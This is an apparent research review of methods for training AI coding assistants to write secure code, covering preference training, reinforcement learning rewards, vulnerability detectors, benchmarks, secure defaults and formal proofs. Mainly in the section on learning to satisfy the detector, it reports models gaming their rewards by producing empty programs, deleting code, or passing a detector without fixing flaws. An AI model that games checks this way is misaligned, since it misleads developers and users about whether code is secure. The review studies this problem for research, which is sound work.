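A flaw in an unmaintained program may stay there until the program goes offline, so the best time to prevent it is while the assistant is writing the code. Model developers could train assistants to prevent such flaws, but the training could have several aims, and pursuing one can work against another.

Researchers have mostly trained for *fewer flaws per program*. An assistant trained this way would build the shop's search form with the safe database command. Reducing attack surface, in the strict sense, means training for *less exposure*. The assistant would still build the search form the owner asked for, but it would leave out an administration page that nobody requested, let the form read only the product list, and rely on fewer outside packages. Developers could also train for *more varied output*, so that an attacker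 who finds a flaw in one program can't reuse it on many others.

All the training methods described below aim to reduce the number of flaws. None of them counts open pages, permissions or packages, or rewards variety. Functional tests don't limit exposure either, because they catch a requested page that is missing but not an unnecessary page that was added.

The evidence supports training coding assistants to write code with fewer flaws, if the reward comes from running the code. Training for less exposure seems worth trying, but training for variety would probably backfire.

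### How secure-code training works

Models can usually explain SQL injection, so ignorance is only part of why they write vulnerable code. Wu and colleagues' *SoK*, which also tested whether models copy flaws from nearby code, concludes that the harder part is getting models to apply what they know without breaking the code.

The early methods SVEN (2023) and SafeCoder (2024) trained models to prefer the repaired version of public code over the flawed one. The two versions of the shop's form differ by only a line or two, so if every word counted equally, the model would mostly learn the rest of the page. Kadam explains that both methods therefore count only the parts that changed. SVEN raised one small model's share of secure code from 59% to 92%, but Livshits notes that this kind of training may make the code work less often.

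Preference training compares two answers to the same request. In its most common form, the training minimizes

$$-\log\sigma\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi(s\mid x)}{\pi_0(s\mid x)}-\log\frac{\pi(v\mid x)}{\pi_0(v\mid x)}\right]\right)$$

Here $x$ is the request, $s$ the secure answer and $v$ the vulnerable one. $\pi$ is the probability that the model gives a particular answer, and $\pi_0$ is the same probability before training. The function $\sigma$ maps any number to one between 0 and 1, and $\beta$ controls how far training may move the model from its starting point. The quantity falls as the secure answer becomes more likely and the vulnerable one less likely. ProSec, a later method, applies preference training to pairs of AI-written programs.

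In reinforcement learning, nobody has to supply the secure answer. The model makes several attempts at a task, a grader scores them, and the training makes the better attempts more likely. Wang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *SecureVibe*, trained an agent this way on whole software projects, using the model Qwen 3.5 35B. An attempt scored 1 if the code worked and passed the security tests, 0.5 if it only worked, and −0.5 if it failed both sets of tests. Attempts that produced no usable change scored even lower. The training then compared each score $r_i$ with the scores of the other attempts at the same task:

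$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

A positive $A_i$ makes the attempt more likely, and a negative one makes it less likely. For example, four attempts might include one that fails (scoring −0.5), two that work but are insecure (0.5 each), and one that works and is secure (1). The two that work but are insecure get an $A_i$ of about +0.2 each, so training slightly encourages them. If the failed attempt had also produced a working but insecure program, all three insecure programs would get about −0.6, and training would discourage them. The agent therefore learns to write working code first and secure code later.

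If all the attempts work but none is secure, they get equal scores and the agent learns nothing. For such cases, Wang and colleagues tried giving one copy of the model a hint about the likely weakness, then training the model without the hint to choose more like the copy that had it.

Security tests take a lot of work to write, so some researchers use a vulnerability detector as the grader instead. In Wu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Secure Code Generation via Online Reinforcement Learning with Vulnerability Reward Model*, the detector is itself a language model. Their system, SecCoderX, works in three stages:

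1. An AI model reads code with known vulnerabilities, imagines projects that might need similar code, and writes ordinary-looking coding tasks for them. This produced 24,000 tasks covering 24 weakness classes.
2. The researchers train a smaller model to judge whether a program contains a particular weakness.
3. The coding model attempts the tasks, and its reward depends on the detector's verdict and on how closely the code resembles what the model wrote before training.

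The resemblance matters because the easiest way to avoid flaws is to write almost nothing. An answer that passes the detector and keeps about the same length and 80% of the structure of the original scores 7.6. Leaving the flaw in and changing nothing else scores 2. Deleting more than half of the code scores −3 or less, even if the detector flags nothing in the remaining code.

This reward works against the other two aims. An answer that fixes the flaw but is 40% shorter scores at most 1.5, less than an answer that leaves the flaw in, even if the missing 40% was a page that nobody needed. The reward also discourages variety because it favors code that keeps its old structure.

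### Code that is safer because it no longer works

To measure whether security training breaks code, Wu and colleagues used the *effective safety rate*, which gives each secure answer credit in proportion to how well it works. They compared SecCoderX with the two older methods on three small models:

| Model | Untrained | SafeCoder | ProSec | SecCoderX |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CodeLlama 7B | 20.0% | 17.2% | 11.6% | 21.9% |
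| Qwen2.5-Coder 3B | 28.4% | 19.5% | 13.1% | 31.9% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 32.5% | 20.2% | 20.5% | 35.8% |

Both older methods left all three models worse off than no security training. SecCoderX improved all three, but only slightly, by between 2.0 and 3.5 percentage points. The improvement of about 10% in the paper's summary is relative to the starting rate.

It is hard to judge a security gain without functional tests. *On Fixing Insecure AI-Generated Code through Model Fine-Tuning and Prompting Strategies* (Jahromi, Tahir and colleagues, May 2026) compared further training with better prompts. The researchers gave five models ten unfinished programs in each of four languages and added up the severity of the weaknesses in the results. Training on handwritten secure answers, which was possible for four of the models, cut the total by 76% to 83%. The best prompting method, in which the model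 first wrote its own instructions for secure coding, cut it by 53% to 69%. Both reductions are relative to the models' original output, although the paper's summary seems to describe the training figure as a gain over that prompting method. The researchers did not test whether the programs worked, so some of the weaknesses may have disappeared along with the features that contained them.

Security training can make an agent better at writing working code. In *SecureVibe*, the trained agent wrote working code 13.6 percentage points more often on SusVibes and improved by up to 4.1 points on general programming tasks. But the version trained with hints wrote working code less often on both training benchmarks, apparently because the hints made it focus too much on security.

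Some reported losses may also be caused by the benchmark. When Kadam trained the model Gemma 4 31B to write better code, its success rate on HumanEval+ fell by 8 to 11 points, but its performance on programming contests held after the model's training did not change significantly. The model had probably seen HumanEval+ before, and its initial score of 96% left little room for improvement.

### Learning to satisfy the detector

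A model rewarded for passing a vulnerability detector may learn to pass it without writing more secure code. In one case that Kadam describes, researchers rewarded a model only for code quality, and it learned to produce empty programs and comments. Such output is easy to spot, but a program that looks more secure and still has the same vulnerability is much harder to notice.

In *Secure Agentic Coding through Counterexample-Grounded Feedback*, Le, Jang and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.4-mini revise its answers to the CWEval tasks for five rounds, with feedback from one of four sources. They measured the increase in the share of code that each source rated secure, and the increase in the share that hidden tests showed to be both working and secure.

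| Source of feedback | Reported gain (points) | Gain on hidden tests (points) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| FALCON, which attacks the running program and examines what happens | 33.3 | 25.2 |
| CodeQL, a static analysis tool | 5.0 | 6.7 |
| An AI judge that reads the code | 16.0 | 0 |
| Security tests written by an AI, including the expected results | 11.8 | −1.7 |

The AI judge reported steady progress, but the code did no better on the hidden tests. FALCON, the researchers' own system, did much better, probably because it is easier to judge security from a record of what a program did than from its source code. GPT-5.2 was correct 88% of the time when it read such a record, compared with 61% when it read the source code. FALCON helped much less on the realistic projects in SusVibes, where the share of secure solutions rose by three to five percentage points.

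The same pattern appeared when Le and colleagues trained two small models with these signals as rewards. Training raised every version's score on its own reward, but the versions trained with FALCON did better on hidden tests than those trained with static analysis or a learned detector. Combining FALCON with either of the other signals worked better still.

Learned detectors are poor graders partly because they make many mistakes. SecCoderX's detector scored slightly better overall than GPT-4.1 on standard tests, yet about four in ten of the programs it flagged had no vulnerability, and it missed about one in five vulnerable ones. A static tool can have the opposite problem and flag nothing. *SecureCodeRL* (Sijwali and Saha, 2026) included a static tool's warnings in its reward, but the tool raised none in the paper's small evaluation, so the experiment provides no evidence of a security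 gain.

Kadam tested all three kinds of training on Gemma 4 31B. The rewards and training examples came from static analysis and functional tests. For a fair comparison, the untrained model also got four attempts per task, and a program picked the best one using the same kind of analysis.

| | Untrained, one attempt | Untrained, best of four | Secure examples | Preference training | Reinforcement learning |
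| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Programs with a security warning | 44.8% | 35.6% | 32.1% | 28.5% | 27.7% |
| Working and secure on CWEval | 49.5% | 55.4% | 53.7% | 54.8% | 56.2% |
| Working and secure on BaxBench | 33.0% | 40.1% | 36.7% | 39.4% | 38.2% |

The trained models also got four attempts. Training reduced the warnings but didn't measurably increase the share of programs that both worked and were secure. The margin of error on CWEval is about seven points, so the test could have missed a modest gain. Kadam's wider re-test of published security methods showed the same pattern. Of the 29 methods, 23 produced fewer warnings than picking the best of several attempts, but only six produced more code that both worked and was secure.

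Training against a detector could also make the remaining flaws more alike. If several developers use the same detector, their models will learn to avoid only the mistakes it catches. Code from different companies' assistants would then have fewer flaws in total, but a larger share of them would be of the same few kinds. No experiment seems to have tested this, though comparing models' flaws before and after training would be an easy check.

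### Weaknesses that the training did not cover

Security training is much less useful if it prevents only the mistakes in the training examples. Jahromi and colleagues couldn't test whether it does more, because they trained the models on handwritten solutions to the same ten programs they used for testing. Even on those programs, the results were mixed. Training eliminated SQL injection but reduced one model's failures to check input by only a third. In 7.5% to 15% of cases, depending on the model, the trained version introduced a kind of weakness that wasn't there before. Prompting methods introduced new kinds of weakness more often. Models told to write secure code sometimes checked input with a text pattern that an attacker could use to slow the program down, or added logging that was open to log injection.

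A security gain on one test may not carry over to another. In the SecCoderX comparison, SafeCoder and ProSec both raised the security scores of all three models on CyberSecEval, which searches code for insecure patterns, but lowered all three models' scores on CWEval, which runs the code. SafeCoder, for example, took Qwen2.5-Coder 7B from 62% to 68% on CyberSecEval and from 34% to 19% on CWEval. Part of the drop is probably due to broken code, which rarely passes a security test.

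The best evidence that training can carry over to new classes of weakness comes from *SecureVibe*. On classes absent from the training tasks, the share of solutions that both worked and were secure rose by 11.5 points on SusVibes and 7.1 points on BaxBench. However, the style of exercise was familiar to the agent, because some of the training tasks were built with the same procedure as SusVibes and the rest closely resembled BaxBench. Some of the gain may also come from the agent writing working code more often.

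This training may have carried over because thinking about who might misuse a feature is useful for any weakness, whereas learning the safe database command helps only with SQL injection. Wang and colleagues had found that a less secure agent was less than half as likely as a more secure one to plan and test for security risks that the request didn't mention. They therefore trained their own agent on planning and testing as well as on secure code. An agent trained on about the same amount of data, but without the planning and test-writing examples, wrote less secure code.

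### Secure defaults and checks after the code is written

Secure defaults in libraries and languages can prevent some flaws without training any model, as those in Python's signature-checking library did in the 32-model study. They also protect code written by people, don't rely on a detector that a model could evade, and keep working when a developer switches models.

Defaults have limits, though. Livshits cites research in which models often fell back on outdated practices, so a new default may not protect a program written in the old style. A library also can't determine that the shop's orders should be private. For flaws with a standard fix, such as SQL injection, I would still start with defaults. Model developers could then train assistants to choose the safe library, which should be easier than teaching them to write every detail of the same protection by hand.

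Checking code after an assistant writes it also works with any model, and the check can use the best tools available when the program goes online. On CWEval, feedback from FALCON raised the share of the small model GPT-5.4-nano's code that was both working and secure from 53% to 77%. This was higher than the larger Claude Opus 4.8 scored without the feedback.

The quality of the check matters a lot. In *RiskyPy* (Chenail-Larcher, Lunghi and colleagues, 2026), two small models wrote 101 Python programs and revised any that drew warnings from Bandit, a static analysis tool.

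| | Qwen3-4B, before | Qwen3-4B, after | Seed-Coder-8B, before | Seed-Coder-8B, after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No warnings | 10% | 53% | 5% | 59% |
| Working | 57% | 30% | 72% | 38% |
| Both | 3% | 18% | 2% | 26% |

The revisions broke about half of the working programs, but the share of programs that worked and had no warnings still rose considerably. When the models instead reviewed their own code without a tool, the result was worse than no review. According to a second scanner, the share of programs that were working and secure fell from 20% to 8% for one model and from 22% to 12% for the other. If a vibe coder's shop stops working after a security check, they may well ask the assistant to undo the change.

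### The argument of "LLMs + Security = Trouble"

Livshits argues that AI checkers can never make AI-written code secure. The most valuable vulnerabilities tend to lie behind long chains of unusual conditions, and a checker with a limited budget can explore only a few of these chains, so it may find nothing even when a flaw exists. An attacker can concentrate on one target for as long as it takes.

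Livshits is right that checking can't guarantee security, and this is a strong argument about banks and operating systems, whose attackers will pay for a rare flaw. It applies less well to thousands of small shops whose code is written by AI. The feedback loop depends on common flaws that attackers can find easily and use many times, and an imperfect checker is most likely to catch these. If it removed the common flaws and missed the rare ones, attackers would have much less to reuse, so checking can still be well worth doing.

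A *formal proof* can guarantee that a program has a certain property for every input of a given kind. A computer checks the proof, so nobody has to trust the AI that wrote it. Livshits doubts that proofs suit vibe coding, because someone has to confirm what the program should do and decide what to do when a proof fails. People who accept every change without reading it are unlikely to do either carefully. Astrogator, one of the systems he discusses, has the user approve a precise description of the task. It verified 83% of the correct programs and caught 92% of the incorrect ones, which leaves a good number of cases for a person to sort out.

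The effort needed to write proofs is falling quickly. *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a project with Anthropic's partner Theorem in which Claude wrote machine-checked proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries, in some cases after repairing bugs it had found. By comparison, experts needed 20 person-years to verify the seL4 operating system kernel.

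This answers part of Livshits's objection. Some properties, such as the absence of memory errors, are desirable in almost any program, so an AI can prove them without asking the owner anything. But each proof covers only the property it states. The proofs for one RISC-V chip library, for example, show that single-threaded test programs can't crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size. They don't cover larger inputs or other kinds of flaw. No proof can establish the shop's privacy rule until someone states who may see an order. Since broken access control is so common in vibe-coded applications, Livshits's point about the human in the process still applies to much of that software.

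Livshits would prefer to prevent insecure code as the model generates it, such as by always inserting a length check before the program reads from a list. Most models write from beginning to end, so halfway through a program it is impossible to know whether a later line will make text entered by a visitor safe. Livshits therefore favors *diffusion models*, which work on the whole program at once. He also observes that most security fixes are small and local, often a line or two.

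He argues for this design but doesn't test it, and results from an earlier method suggest that it might make models worse at writing working code. Kadam describes a system whose creators wrote separate rules for each of 91 tasks, based on the weakness that the task might lead a model to introduce. The rules reduced Llama 3 8B's success rate on functional tests from 82% to 72%. Someone also has to know in advance which rule a task needs. That is feasible for memory errors and SQL injection, where the fix is local and well known, but secure defaults already prevent many of these flaws. It would be much harder for a missing permission check, because the right rule depends on what the owner wants to allow.

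### Varied output as a defense

The case for variety is that it could protect even owners who never update anything, which neither patches nor better models can do.

The main objection is that a model that tries more approaches may make more mistakes, because there are often only a few secure ways to do something and many insecure ones. Suppose an assistant builds 1,000 search forms and makes the same mistake in 50 of them. After training for variety, it makes ten different mistakes in 15 forms each, or 150 in total. As in the earlier illustration, finding a flaw takes 100 hours and using it on one form takes one hour.

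An attacker with 150 hours could break into all 50 of the flawed uniform programs, but only 15 of the varied ones. With more than 450 hours, the attacker would break into more of the varied programs than the uniform ones. So variety would protect against attackers with little time and help those with a lot. If AI cut the time needed to find a flaw to one hour, the attacker would do better against the varied programs after only 54 hours, because variety protects programs by making attackers repeat their search, and each search would be shorter.

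The numbers are invented, and the case for variety would be stronger if it added fewer flaws. In the closest measurement, Wu and colleagues removed the part of SecCoderX's reward that favors the original structure. The safety rate rose by 2.0 points, but the code's functional score fell by 5.6, leaving the effective safety rate almost unchanged. Nogueira and colleagues found that asking for unconventional solutions to contest problems barely reduced the overlap in failures, so code can look different and still fail in the same way.

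Variety is more useful before a program goes online, when an assistant can write four versions and keep the safest, as in Kadam's comparison. The programs people use may then be more alike, but more of them will be secure.

### Who would pay, and who publishes scores

A model developer pays for security training once, while users pay for checks on every task. Among the methods Kadam re-tested, trained models typically needed one model call per task, methods that used feedback from tools about five, and teams of agents about eight. Training could help vibe coders the most, since someone who doesn't read the code is unlikely to pay for repeated checks.

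Developers of coding assistants have a weak commercial reason to train them to write secure code. A shop owner notices immediately if the search form on their website doesn't work but may never notice that it is insecure, and much of the harm from a break-in falls on the shop's customers. Large companies that buy assistants have more reason to ask for secure code, because they have to deal with the consequences of a break-in. Services that both build and host websites also have more reason to ask for it, since one shared flaw could expose many of their customers at once.

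Security training can be cheap. Kadam's fine-tuning cost $5,900 in total, though the models were far smaller than the best assistants. For a company selling an assistant, the greater risk is that the training makes the product worse at ordinary work. *SecureVibe* reports gains in general programming, which suggests that developers can avoid this.

More capable models already tend to write more secure code, so developers may also expect security to improve without special training. But on SusVibes, even the leading models still produce working code much more often than code that is also secure.

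Kadam lists SusVibes, a security benchmark for generated code, among the benchmarks that model announcements and independent leaderboards reported most often in 2026. Its public scores let buyers compare models and give developers a reason to improve, but it is only one benchmark, and new models may have been trained on the public fixes its tasks are based on. OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified, a popular test of general programming, in February 2026 because of that kind of contamination. SusVibes scores are also a poor measure of exposure, since an assistant can pass the tests for a feature while adding a page that nobody asked for.
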